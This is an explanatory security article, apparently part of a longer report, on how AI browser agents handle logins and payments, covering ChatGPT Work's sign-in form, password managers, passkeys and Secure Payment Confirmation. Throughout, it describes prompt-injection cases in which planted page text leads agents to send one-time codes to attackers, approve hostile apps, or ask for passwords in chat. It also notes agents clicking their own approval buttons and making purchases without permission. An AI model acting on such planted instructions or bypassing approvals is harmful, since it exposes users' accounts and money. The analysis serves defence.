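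Takeover also protects only what the user types during it. In OpenAI's own example of prompt injection, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and recent emails. The agent then reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. This attack involves no takeover, because the agent can already read the inbox and doesn't have to ask the user for anything.

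### The sign-in form in ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, at first avoided the problem by refusing to sign in. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that its cloud browser accepts no credentials and can't use password managers, and that a task stops if a site requires a login. On 25 August, OpenAI added sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the process:

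1. The agent reaches a supported sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and where the user's information would go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the user the website's address and a preview of its sign-in form. The user can also inspect the live page.
4. The user types the username and password into ChatGPT's own secure form, and may also have to enter a security code.
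5. The username and password go directly to the remote browser. The model can't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
6. The agent continues in the signed-in session, which stays available for later tasks until it expires.

This improves on the older design because another model checks the destination before the user types anything, and the user sees the address in the sign-in request. OpenAI doesn't explain how it hides the password after it reaches the remote page and before the site accepts it, which matters because some agents can read fields that look masked on screen.

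Users can still take over the whole browser when the agent gets stuck. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to one simple site through the form on an iPhone, but had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA on another. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. Sometimes ChatGPT prompted the reviewer to take over, but the screen was frozen or no login panel appeared.

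### Where the password goes

Suppose the agent is paying the electricity bill, follows the link to power-billing.example and pauses at the login page. If the review model finds nothing wrong, ChatGPT shows the user the address, a preview that looks exactly like the power company's form, and a box for the password. The user asked the agent to pay the bill and expects to sign in, so they type the password. ChatGPT's form sends it directly to the remote browser, which enters it on the attacker's page.

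In this case, OpenAI has kept its promise that the model would not see the password. But the password goes "directly to the remote browser", and whoever controls the page open there receives it.

The attacker can also relay any one-time code that the user enters. A passkey would stop the attack, but the user normally can't use a passkey from their phone or laptop in a cloud browser. So if an account accepts either a passkey or a password, a user who takes over a cloud browser will tend to type the password, which a fake site can steal.

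Only the first promise can pass the structural test, and it does if the software hides what the user types regardless of what the model does. The second promise is behavioural, because an attacker who chooses every action the agent takes can open the fake page and trigger the sign-in request. After that, only the judgement of the review model and the user can keep the password from the attacker.

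User takeover can protect only passwords that the user enters in the form. A hijacked agent could claim that the form is broken and ask for the password in the chat, where the model would read it. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation, but it relies on them to follow that advice.

### What the review model can catch

The review model's one clear advantage over the agent is that its only job is to look for deception. The agent also has to finish a task, which can lead it to disregard a strange address. AgentBait's Supervisor used a similar division of labour and blocked most, but not all, attacks.

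A second model helps less against a good copy of a real page than against planted instructions. Instructions that hijack the agent may have no effect on a reviewer with a different task, but a convincing forgery can fool both. The reviewer would then need the company's real address, which helped most of the models in CredLeakBench. OpenAI doesn't say whether its review model receives official domains, how it treats plain HTTP or how often it misses a fake page.

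Any attacker with a suitable subscription could also test a new phishing page by sending their own agent to it and seeing whether the sign-in form appears. If it doesn't, they could change the page and try again, much as LoginTrap's automated process tested and reworded its popups. OpenAI could make this harder by detecting repeated attempts, but a reviewer that catches most of today's phishing pages may catch far fewer of those that attackers have tested against it.

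### A password manager that sees the wrong page

A password manager gives users some protection against their own inattention, because the missing suggestion on a fake page is a warning. A cloud browser can remove this protection. With ChatGPT's, the bank's page is open on OpenAI's computer, while the user's own browser has a ChatGPT page open. A password manager on the user's laptop compares its saved logins with ChatGPT's address, so the bank login doesn't match even when the bank's page is real. It might even offer the user's ChatGPT password, the only one that matches.

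The user then has to copy the bank password from the vault and paste it into the form. They would do the same if the remote page were fake, so the missing suggestion no longer helps them spot a fake. The user's own browser can't warn them about a known phishing site either, because it never loads the site. OpenAI confirms that the cloud browser doesn't use the saved passwords or extensions in the user's personal browser.

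A password manager can still help if it runs in the browser where the page is open, or if the agent's software reliably gives it the page's address. In its August release notes, OpenAI says that the cloud browser "supports the use of password managers for simple, safe login", but doesn't explain how a password manager gets the address or whether it blocks filling when the address is wrong.

Support widened on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI let its dots sign in to supported websites with saved logins. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the login can come from a connected 1Password vault, the password manager on the user's phone, or OpenAI's ChatGPT Password Manager.

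The 1Password route is the best documented. The user picks a saved login in 1Password, checks the website address there and approves the login, and the model doesn't see the password. 1Password says it fills the login directly into the sign-in form and lets the user choose if more than one saved login matches, which suggests that it compares addresses on this route too. Its documentation for Claude says the extension won't fill a login that doesn't match the page, even if the user approves it, but its general product description doesn't cover this case.

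Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT Password Manager and no instructions from OpenAI for using a phone's own password manager. To offer only the password saved for the remote site, the phone would need to get the site's address from ChatGPT, because the app on its screen is ChatGPT, not the bank's app. If the phone instead lets the user choose any saved password, it saves typing but does not protect against phishing.

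### Taking over on the user's own computer

Gemini in Chrome avoids this problem because it works in the user's own browser. The user can click "Take over task" at any time, and Gemini asks them to do so for steps they need to complete themselves. They finish the step in the same tab and click "Resume" or "Give back task". The address bar shows the page's real address, and the browser can offer a saved password or passkey as usual. The password manager's domain check protects users only if they let it fill in the login instead of typing the password.

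Google is less clear about what Gemini can see. It says that Google Password Manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini, but this concerns sign-ins that Gemini performs with the user's permission. Gemini may well stop reading the tab when the user takes over to type a password, but Google doesn't say so on the help page.

OpenAI's desktop app works similarly. According to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. The browser also supports autofill, password management and extensions. OpenAI tells users to enter credentials only in the browser and never in the chat, but it doesn't repeat the promise it makes for the secure form, that the model can't see what users enter.

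| Design | What the provider says the model sees during entry | What can check the destination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (retired) | No screenshots while the user is in control | The user |
| Secure form in ChatGPT Work | Not the username or password | A review model and the user |
| Built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Not stated | The user, and a password manager if it fills the login |
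| "Take over task" in Gemini in Chrome | Not stated for takeover | The user, and a password manager or passkey if the user chooses one |

The cloud designs therefore come with a clearer promise about the model, while the local ones give the user better tools for checking the site. A product could offer both, and 1Password for Claude comes close.

### The user as the last check

OpenAI asks users to check website addresses and sign-in previews, and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site. To do this well, a user has to read the address from the right, notice a missing letter or an http connection, and know the company's real domain. It is hard to know the real domain of a power company whose website you visit four times a year. The models in CredLeakBench had the same difficulty.

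The preview might make users easier to fool. It can expose a crude fake, but a phishing page copied from the original will produce a preview that looks the same as the real one. A user who doesn't remember the address is likely to rely on the page's familiar appearance, which is the easiest part to copy.

Takeover also changes how people arrive at a login page. Someone who opens their bank from a bookmark has chosen the destination before they see the form. An agent's sign-in request may reach the user's phone an hour after they set the task. They haven't seen the email that led the agent to the page, and the provider has told them to expect sign-in requests. An odd request isn't a reliable warning sign, because Google lists asking the user to take over unnecessarily among the mistakes Gemini can make. Users who have dealt with frozen screens and missing login panels may be even less surprised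 by another odd request.

The default setting in ChatGPT Work, "Always ask", gives users an earlier chance to notice a wrong address. ChatGPT requests permission before it opens any new website, so a careful user would see power-billing.example before the page opens and again before signing in. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT decides whether to open the site and interrupts only if the address seems unsafe. "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, removes that check.

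Users can also allow or block individual websites. If the browser refused to open any site that wasn't on the allowed list, a hijacked agent couldn't reach the fake page. But OpenAI describes no such setting. Under the strictest default, the browser prompts the user about a site that isn't on the list, and the user can still approve it.

The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to check that the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says that Gemini's safeguards aren't meant to replace it.

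This advice conflicts with the main reason for using an agent. OpenAI advertises that the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes their computer. Google lets subscribers to its most expensive plan start up to 200 multi-step tasks a day, and Gemini can run several at once. Nobody can watch that many tasks closely, and someone who tried would save little time.

None of these help pages gives a figure for how often users notice a wrong address during a takeover. Results from ordinary phishing tests wouldn't apply directly, because people in those tests usually judge a message or page they opened themselves. In a takeover, an assistant they trust has found the page and a review model has already allowed it. A useful experiment would give users an agent, send some of the agents to fake sites and count how many users typed their password there.

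### How the chances multiply

Without such measurements, a calculation can only illustrate how the checks work together. In a takeover with a review model, the attacker gets the password if three things happen:

P(password stolen) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(U | F, R)

F means that the agent reaches a fake page and asks the user to sign in. R means that the review model misses the fake, and U means that the user misses it too. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the user misses a fake page that the review model has missed.

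The probabilities below are invented, except for the 93%, which is the share of runs in LoginTrap in which older agents followed the attacker's login link.

| Case | Agent asks for login on fake page | Review misses it | User misses it | Password stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Targeted user | 93% | 20% | 50% | 9.3% |
| Targeted user who trusts the review | 93% | 20% | 90% | 16.7% |
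| Same user, page tested against the review model | 93% | 90% | 90% | 75.3% |

In the first case, the attacker gets the password in one task out of 2,000. That may be safe for many people, but someone who ran 1,000 independent tasks at the same rate would have about a 39% chance of losing a password at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

The third case shows why the checks can't be treated as independent. The review model removes the clumsy fakes, so the ones that reach the user are more convincing than average. The user may also look less carefully because they know ChatGPT has already checked. The review still helps in this example, since without it the attacker would succeed in 46.5% of attempts against a user who misses half of all fakes. But it helps less than it would if the user stayed equally careful.

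Unlike better reviewing, a working domain check can reduce the product to zero. If software releases the password only on a matching address, the chance that it accepts power-billing.example is zero, however persuasive the page or careless the user. This holds only under the conditions described for password managers, and only if the user doesn't bypass the check by typing the password into the form.

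### When the request itself is fake

The attacks so far faked only the website, but an attacker could also fake the request to sign in. In October 2025, SquareX, the company behind Passkeys Pwned, demonstrated this against the AI browsers Atlas and Comet. *AI Browsers Atlas and Comet Found Vulnerable to Sidebar Spoofing Attacks* (Enterprise Security Tech, 2025) reports that a malicious browser extension covered the assistant's sidebar with an identical-looking copy that could intercept everything the user did in it. The fake assistant could then send users to phishing sites, tell them to run harmful scripts or persuade them to grant access to their accounts.

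As with Passkeys Pwned, the attack needs a malicious extension in the user's browser. An extension with access to every page could often steal a password from a genuine login form. With the fake sidebar, the attacker can also impersonate the assistant and ask for information the user had not planned to enter. An agent that regularly pauses to request passwords makes this easier, because users learn that such requests are normal.

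A similar deception might work without an extension, because anyone can copy the appearance of ChatGPT's sign-in form. An attacker could send an email saying that a ChatGPT task is waiting for a login, with a link to a page that imitates the form. The review model wouldn't run, since no agent is involved, and the attacker would choose the "website address" shown beside the password box. The real address would appear only in the browser's address bar, where the user would need to check that the form belonged to OpenAI.

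An attacker can also forge the user's response to a genuine request. Many approval prompts need only a click, which a script can generate. Browsers mark script-generated clicks as artificial, but the program that shows the prompt has to check for the mark. Clicks sent through a browser's automation tools can pass even this check, so an agent that can reach its own approval button can approve its own request.

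Typing a password is safer in this respect because a hijacked agent that doesn't know the password can't complete the secure form just by clicking. Saved logins lose this advantage if a click is enough to release them, so it matters where the user gives approval. 1Password says that approval for its new agent platform takes place on the user's own device, which a cloud agent's clicks normally can't reach.

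As with passkeys, a prompt drawn by the operating system offers better protection, especially if it requires a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI uses this method for purchases. ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, items, total and card, and the user authorises the payment with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID (OpenAI, *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, 2026).

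A web page can still display a convincing picture of a system prompt. Touching the fingerprint sensor in response has no effect, because the operating system hasn't requested a fingerprint. But if the user types a password into the fake prompt, it goes to the attacker. System prompts therefore protect best when they require something the user can't type.

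## Can a card number be tied to one shop the way a passkey is tied to one site?

A password manager can refuse to fill a bank password on a fake page because it has saved the bank's real address. A saved card has no such address, because people use their cards at shops they have never visited before. When someone buys from boot-outlet.example for the first time, the shop's address won't match anything in the vault, whether or not the shop is honest.

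A list of shops where the user has already paid wouldn't solve this, because it would also flag every honest shop that is new to the user. Many shops also show a payment company's card form, and the form's web address may be the same for honest and dishonest sellers.

A card number is a reusable secret, like a password, although it isn't a credential in the sense used so far because it doesn't sign anyone in. Someone running a fake shop can collect the number, expiry date and security code and try them at other shops.

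### Asking before the card goes in

Password managers and browsers mostly ask the user before filling in a card. 1Password fills logins only on the websites saved with them, but offers names and addresses on any site. Its extension shows an alert before it fills in card details. The browser draws this alert, so a web page can't hide it or disguise it as a cookie notice.

The alert prevents a card from being filled without the user noticing, but the user must still decide whether the shop should have the card. The alert looks the same at honest and dishonest shops, and someone who wants to buy something expects to see it.

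In August 2025, 1Password made a similar alert for personal details optional. Five months later, Hall and Sen described the prompts for cards and contact details as required, but also advised people who use AI browsers to turn them on. Anyone who lets an agent shop should probably check the setting, because an agent may be able to trigger autofill while the extension is unlocked. The alert could then be the only thing that stops a hijacked agent from filling in the card. As with passkey prompts, an agent that controls the whole desktop might still be able to approve the alert.

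Some browsers also ask for the card's security code before they fill in a saved card. This stops an agent that doesn't know the code from using the card without the user. However, the code is the same at every shop, and fake shops routinely ask for it. A user who enters it for a fake shop gives the thief the last detail needed to use the card.

### Handing the payment to the user

Agent makers can also leave the last step of a payment to the user. Google says that Gemini in Chrome "may ask you to take over" to finalise a financial transaction. Mangalam is more definite in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*, reporting that Google's Spark agent hands back control before payments. Google's wording is the safer guide, because the company also warns that Gemini can mistakenly buy something without permission. It tells users that they are responsible for such purchases.

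If the agent hands control to the user before payment, the user can check the shop, the goods and the total. But the user still has to judge whether the shop the agent chose is honest. Agents aren't very good at judging that either, and in ScamWorld they sometimes went ahead with a payment even after expressing suspicion.

The handover to the user may also come too late to protect the card number. A script on the page can read the number as soon as someone fills it in, before anyone presses "Pay". Leaving the final click to the user stops the agent from making an unwanted purchase, but it protects the number only if the agent hasn't already entered it.

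### A passkey that signs the payment

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is the closest equivalent to a passkey's tie to one site. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) describes how a passkey signs the payee and amount of a particular payment. A FIDO Alliance white paper by Findon, Grossar and colleagues explains that the passkey belongs to the bank that issued the card, or to the card network acting for that bank.

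The buyer can create the passkey in the bank's app or during a purchase. In W3C's example, the shop's page opens a frame from the bank, which checks the buyer's identity with a texted code and then offers to create the passkey. Other sites can request the passkey only with the bank's permission. Stephen McGruer of Google said at a July 2026 meeting of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) that without this permission, any site could bring up a payment window that names another company and so imply that the two work together.

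Suppose an agent has found boots for 80 dollars at boot-outlet.example, and the buyer has already set up a passkey with bank.example. The payment then works as follows:

1. The buyer or the agent enters the card details and presses "Pay".
2. The shop contacts the bank, which sends back a random challenge and the credential IDs of the buyer's passkeys.
3. The shop passes these to the browser, along with the payee, the amount and a description of the card.
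4. The browser shows the payment details in its own window, which the shop's page can't cover or alter.
5. The buyer agrees and confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
6. The authenticator signs, and the shop forwards the result to the bank.
7. The bank checks the signature and the payment details before it approves the payment.

The authenticator signs in the same way as at an ordinary sign-in, but the client data now includes the payment. Leaving out a few fields, it would look like this:

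`{"type":"payment.get","challenge":"Vx3k…","origin":"https://boot-outlet.example","payment":{"rpId":"bank.example","topOrigin":"https://boot-outlet.example","payeeName":"Boot Outlet","total":{"currency":"USD","value":"80.00"},"instrument":{"details":"****1234"}}}`

At an ordinary sign-in, the browser would refuse this request because boot-outlet.example has no right to use the bank's passkey. SPC deliberately skips that check so that one passkey can work at every shop. The passkey is therefore not tied to a shop, but each signature is. The bank now has to do the comparison that the browser did before:

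| Signed detail | Where the browser gets it | What the bank compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the page that made the request | Its own record | The address the bank expected |
| Address of the outer page, if the request came from a frame | Its own record | The address the bank expected |
| Payee's name, address or both | The shop | The payee in the shop's request to the bank |
| Amount and currency | The shop | The amount in the shop's request to the bank |
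| Description of the card | The shop | The card used for the payment |
| Challenge | The bank, through the shop | The challenge the bank issued |

The shop supplies several of these details, so it can lie about them. W3C gives the example of a shop that asks the bank for $100 but shows the buyer $1. The signature covers the $1 that the buyer saw, so the bank can spot the difference and refuse. In most online payments today, the bank has to trust that the shop showed the right amount, and the buyer may not discover a false one until the statement arrives.

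An ordinary passkey could sign the payment details too, if the bank put them in the challenge. W3C objects that the challenge exists to stop reuse of old signatures, that each bank would have to invent its own format, and that nothing would make the browser show the details to the buyer.

A bank that checks only the signature loses much of the benefit. It also creates a new risk if it uses the same passkey for payments and sign-in, because a dishonest shop could submit the buyer's payment signature to the bank's login page. A bank that checks the type in the signed data would reject the login because the type is "payment.get" and not "webauthn.get", but a bank that skips this check might send the shop a session cookie. W3C suggests that banks can keep payment and sign-in passkeys separate.

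### What a hijacked agent could do

Ordinary passkey prompts name the site but not the purpose. SPC partly fixes this by showing the buyer who will get the money and how much. An agent that can only click can't supply the buyer's fingerprint. If a planted instruction changes the order from one pair of boots to ten, the SPC window will show the higher total. But the window doesn't list the goods, so the buyer can't tell from it whether the agent has ordered a different item at the same price.

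SPC also has a testing mode that weakens this protection by letting developers make an automated browser act as if the buyer had seen and accepted the payment window. W3C says the browser should first confirm that it is running in an automated test. Some agents drive browsers with similar automation tools, so their makers need to keep the model from turning this mode on. The buyer would still have to confirm the use of the passkey, but might do so without having seen the amount.

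A more basic problem for a cloud browser is that SPC currently looks for a passkey on the device where the browser runs, so it can't use one on the buyer's phone or a separate security key. In August 2026, McGruer told W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026) that SPC worked with only one authenticator per platform, and presented proposals to support more. One would support security keys plugged into the computer, which wouldn't help a browser in a data centre.

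### The shop still gets the card number

In W3C's example, the buyer types in the card details before SPC begins, so a fake shop can still get the number. With SPC, the number alone isn't enough for the next payment if the bank asks for a new signature each time.

Banks often don't ask for any confirmation. At a meeting recorded in W3C's *Web Payments WG* (2025), Cip Blujdea of the payment company Stripe said that only 1.5% of US transactions went through 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for checking with the bank that the buyer is genuine. Over half of those checks used one-time codes. A thief with a stolen number can look for a shop where the payment will go through without this check.

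A card token limited to one merchant gives the shop a substitute for the card number that other shops can't charge. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* describes Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens as a way for agents to pay without exposing card details.

### Browser and bank support in 2026

SPC works in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari, according to Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation*. *Intent to Ship*, a 2026 Chromium developers' notice, also says Firefox and Safari haven't implemented it. Google offered to contribute the code to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, but received no reply. W3C's July 2026 text is still a draft and can't advance until two independent browsers support it. Chrome and Edge share most of their code, so they are unlikely to count as two.

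Many passkeys sync between devices, but some payment rules require proof that the buyer has a particular device. Chrome has therefore added a feature that banks wanted, which creates a second key that never leaves the device and also signs the payment details. According to an update quoted by Jacobs (2026), the feature reached stable Chrome for Mac and Windows in February 2026. It was already available on Android.

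Few banks use SPC. The card industry added it to 3-D Secure version 2.3.1 by 2023, but in August 2026 McGruer still described its use as "mostly for pilots". Stripe has run it in the UK with the payments company Wise since 2022. In the pilot, 7% more buyers completed their purchase than with one-time codes, but the gain fell to 1% when Stripe expanded the pilot. Blujdea suggested that Wise's checks already worked well, leaving little room for improvement. Stripe hadn't added more banks because each one required regulatory work.

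Visa has tested SPC with six people, who mostly liked it. Mastercard was looking into it in late 2025. Gerhard Oosthuizen of Entersekt, which makes authentication software for banks, said banks hesitate to adopt SPC because they can't predict what a buyer will see when a shop calls it. He said banks dislike one-time codes but know they work.

Passkeys at checkout are spreading faster than SPC. Mastercard had enabled payment passkeys at over 1,000 shops by late 2025, before it adopted SPC. PYMNTS's *Payment Processors Compete on Checkout With Passkeys* (2026) reports that the payment companies Adyen and Checkout.com are adding passkeys too. Passkeys and SPC are easy to confuse, but a buyer who confirms a payment with a passkey hasn't necessarily signed the payee and amount in SPC's standard form.

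### A true signature for a dishonest sale

Now suppose that the agent, looking for the lowest price, finds boot-outlet.example, a scam site that has no boots to sell. The site uses its own name rather than imitating another shop, and it has a valid certificate and an account that accepts card payments.

The buyer approves the card alert because they want to pay Boot Outlet. The browser's payment window shows Boot Outlet, the shop's real address, $80 and the right card. The buyer touches the fingerprint sensor, and the bank finds that every signed detail matches. It sends the money, but the boots never arrive.

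Nothing in this payment was false except the promise to send the boots. As PYMNTS's *How Banks Can Spot Scams That Pass Authentication* (2026) points out, a bank can correctly identify the payer and still send the money to a scammer. SPC can stop some of the other things that Boot Outlet might try:

| What the shop does | What the bank receives | Can SPC stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the card number elsewhere, and the bank requires SPC | No valid signature for the new payment | Yes |
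| Uses the card number where the bank requires no confirmation | Only the card details | No |
| Shows the buyer $80 but asks the bank for $800 | A signature for $80 | Yes, if the bank compares the amounts |
| Charges $80 and sends nothing | A valid signature for $80 | No |

A thief can reuse a stolen card number without the owner, just like a stolen password. Tying each payment to a payee and amount can make the stolen number useless wherever banks require a signature. But a dishonest sale needs no stolen secret, because the buyer authorises the payment. It passes the same checks whether the buyer or an agent picked the shop.

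Stripe's results with Wise also suggest that a signature fails to prevent a good deal of fraud. Fraud was only slightly lower than in similar transactions, although Stripe had expected a larger drop. Blujdea gave two possible reasons: customers who dispute purchases they really made, and thieves who register their own passkey for someone else's card. SPC can't stop those thieves if the bank accepts a stolen one-time code during registration.

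Developers are now considering what a buyer could sign before sending an agent to shop. McGruer said Google doesn't want agents to use SPC to pose as the buyer, but sees a use for it in confirming the buyer's "mandate", meaning what the agent may do. According to the agenda of W3C's *Workshop* (2026), held in September, the FIDO Alliance's payments group is still exploring how to authorise agents and prove what buyers intended. A mandate could limit the agent to $100, which would cap the loss but still allow the payment to Boot Outlet. It could also name the permitted shops, which would give the card something like a password's saved address. But the agent then couldn't buy from new shops, which the user may have sent it to find.

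## How do attackers get into accounts protected by passkeys?

Most sites that accept a passkey also accept something else, such as a password, a texted code or a link sent by email. An attacker needs only one of these to work. If p is the chance that an attack on one way in succeeds, an attacker who knows the options will choose the easiest:

chance of getting in = max(p for the passkey, p for the password, p for account recovery, …)

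Adding a passkey to an account can bring the risk of a break-in through the passkey login close to zero, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the account's weakest login method. Only removing or strengthening the weaker methods does that.

In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed attacks on passkeys and concluded that passkeys largely resist phishing, as claimed. They built two attacks. One needed a corrupted authenticator, and the other needed a change to the list of certificate authorities that the victim's browser trusts. A phisher who can only send messages can do neither, and so has to bypass the passkey.

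### A fake page that asks for something else

A relay attack fails if the fake page asks for a passkey, because the browser checks the page's address before using one. Attackers get around this with what researchers call a downgrade attack, in which the fake page asks for a password or code instead, so the browser never runs the check.

*Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues, 2021) tested such an attack on 51 people, using a copy of Google's login page at login.two-step.online. The participants signed in with a password and a physical security key. The fake page asked for the key, discarded the response because it was useless to an attacker, and then asked for a one-time code. The researchers expected people to see the extra step as added security.

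In the study, 55% of participants fell for the attack, and the researchers judged that another 35% might do so in practice. The other 10% noticed the suspicious email or address before reaching the request for a code, so the study doesn't show that anyone recognised the downgrade itself.

Later versions of the attack don't prompt the victim for a passkey. Dark Reading's *Passkey Redaction Attacks Subvert GitHub, Microsoft Authentication* describes how an attacker who relays a login page can delete the passkey option from it. In 2025, Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* showed how an attacker could get a similar result by making Microsoft's sign-in service treat the victim's browser as one that doesn't support passkeys. The victim sees an error message and a choice of other sign-in methods. The attacker captures what the victim enters, along with the session cookie.

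It is unclear how often criminals do this. Proofpoint had not seen it in real attacks and suggested that attackers still had plenty of easier targets. Biometric Update noted that a recent report of another passkey downgrade had been walked back. But in November 2025 The Hacker News (2025) wrote that attackers had found the technique, and that phishing kits such as Tycoon can steer victims away from their passkeys.

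### Account recovery and new passkeys

Sites keep weaker login options partly because people lose their devices. *Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022) found that losing a device was a predominant fear in user studies. A recovery code sent by email or text lets the owner back in, but it also lets in anyone else who controls the mailbox or phone number. An attacker with that control can request a code from the real site and bypass the passkey, because recovery doesn't require the passkey's signature.

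Good replacements are hard to find. *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (2021) compared 12 recovery methods but did not test them on users. Some of the 12 rely on passwords, according to the 2022 paper. The FIDO Alliance recommends registering spare authenticators, which the 2022 paper calls neither practical nor cost-effective. That objection is weaker now that passkeys can sync between devices, because a user who loses a phone may still have the passkey on a laptop.

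An attacker can also add their own passkey to an account. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* warns about sites that let a user create a passkey after signing in with only a password. On such a site, an attacker who has phished the password can sign in and register one. The browser's check doesn't block the new passkey, because the attacker uses it on the real site.

The sign-in company Okta reports that one extortion group has targeted passkey enrolment at Microsoft 365 customers since April 2026 (Bordjiba, 2026, *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*). The group combines phone calls with phishing sites whose addresses contain the word "passkey". An employee who has heard that their company is introducing passkeys might well expect such a call.

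### Approving the attacker's device

Other attacks take place on the genuine site. No impostor receives a credential, so these aren't strictly credential phishing, but the attacker still gets into the account.

Device-code phishing abuses a sign-in method for televisions, printers and other equipment without a convenient keyboard. Microsoft describes the attack roughly as follows:

1. The attacker asks Microsoft to sign in a new device and receives a short code.
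2. A message about an invoice or shared file leads the victim to the code and to Microsoft's real sign-in page.
3. The victim enters the code, signs in if necessary and confirms.
4. Microsoft gives the attacker an access token for the victim's account.

A passkey should work normally in step 3, because the victim is on Microsoft's real site. The signature proves the victim's identity, and the victim then approves the attacker's session. A victim who is already signed in may not need to use the passkey.

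Device code sign-in does not link the device where the user approves to the device that gains access. Signing in with a passkey by phone uses a Bluetooth check for this purpose, but a device code works from any distance. Following Microsoft's general advice to use phishing-resistant sign-in therefore wouldn't stop this attack by itself.

Microsoft (2025) reported that a group it calls Storm-2372 had been using device codes against governments, NGOs and companies since August 2024. Each code lasts 15 minutes, so codes sent by email often expired before victims used them. Attackers later automated the process so that a fresh code is requested when the victim clicks a link.

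Microsoft links that change to EvilTokens, a criminal service that cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Investigators tied the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*). Device codes were among its most widely used features. Microsoft took it offline in September 2026, seven months after its launch.

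Attackers kept using the method after the service ended. In November 2026, a single operation registered 468 rogue devices to 326 Microsoft 365 accounts at 305 organisations, according to figures from the security company Huntress in ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). Resetting the password doesn't remove such an attacker, because the access belongs to the registered device, which the organisation has to delete. The figures include victims regardless of how they signed in, so they don't show how many had passkeys.

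Microsoft advises organisations to block device-code sign-in wherever they can. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* warns that blocking it can interfere with registering legitimate devices. Huntress also found that around 25% of those who had paid for the Microsoft feature that blocks device-code sign-in hadn't set it up.

### Granting access to a hostile app

In consent phishing, the attacker registers an app with a provider such as Microsoft or Google. A message then leads a signed-in user to the provider's genuine consent screen, where the app asks for access to data such as email and files. If the user approves, the provider gives the app a token for that access. The attack can succeed even when the site's address is correct, the browser is uncompromised and the real user signed in with a passkey, because the user authorised the app.

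The name on the consent screen may not help much. Hossen cites a campaign that Microsoft reported in January 2023, in which attackers abused the process for verifying app publishers.

### What changes when an agent signs in

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents choose a weaker login when a passkey fails, but it seems likely that they would. The user's passkeys usually don't work in a cloud browser, so an agent trying to finish its task has good reason to try another login method. A fake page that showed a passkey error or left out the passkey option would therefore look like any other login to the agent. A person who uses a passkey at their bank every week might wonder why the option was missing.

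A password manager's domain check limits the downgrade but doesn't cover emailed codes. An attacker can request account recovery at the real site and then only needs the agent to pass on the code from the user's inbox.

In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave asked Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, to summarise a public page, in a test that Hossen also cites. Instructions in a comment on the page led the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and post it where the attacker could read it. The same weakness could expose other accounts that send recovery codes to that mailbox, even if the user never asked the agent to open them.

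Device codes are another untested case. An agent working in a signed-in Microsoft account could presumably enter a code if a page presented this as necessary to open a document. The agent would enter the code at Microsoft's real address, so neither a domain check nor a warning about lookalike sites would help. The agents in LoginTrap mostly complied when a page presented a login as necessary, which suggests that some would also enter a device code.

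Researchers have directly tested only one route, the consent screen. In Hossen's experiment, undefended agents approved the hostile app every time, even though the screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". Changing the screen to ask the reader to review the request before approving it made no difference.

Hossen then tried two defences with Claude Haiku 4.5. The first told the agent that only the user's task could authorise access and that it should treat page text as untrusted. In the second, the service itself compared each request with the app and account named in the user's task. The table shows how many runs ended in an approval.

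| Defence | Attack, neutral pages | Attack, labelled pages | Approval the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The labelled pages named the parties' roles in their addresses, marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard consent wording. Real attackers won't label their text as untrusted, so the 7 in 10 result is probably the better guide to real attacks. But it comes from only ten runs, so the true rate for that set-up could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

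Models also differed in how closely they compared the request with the task. When the user named one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all five runs. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and didn't try. Hossen ran the main tests in June 2026, so they don't cover the newest models. The test service never required a new sign-in before approval, as some real services do for sensitive permissions.

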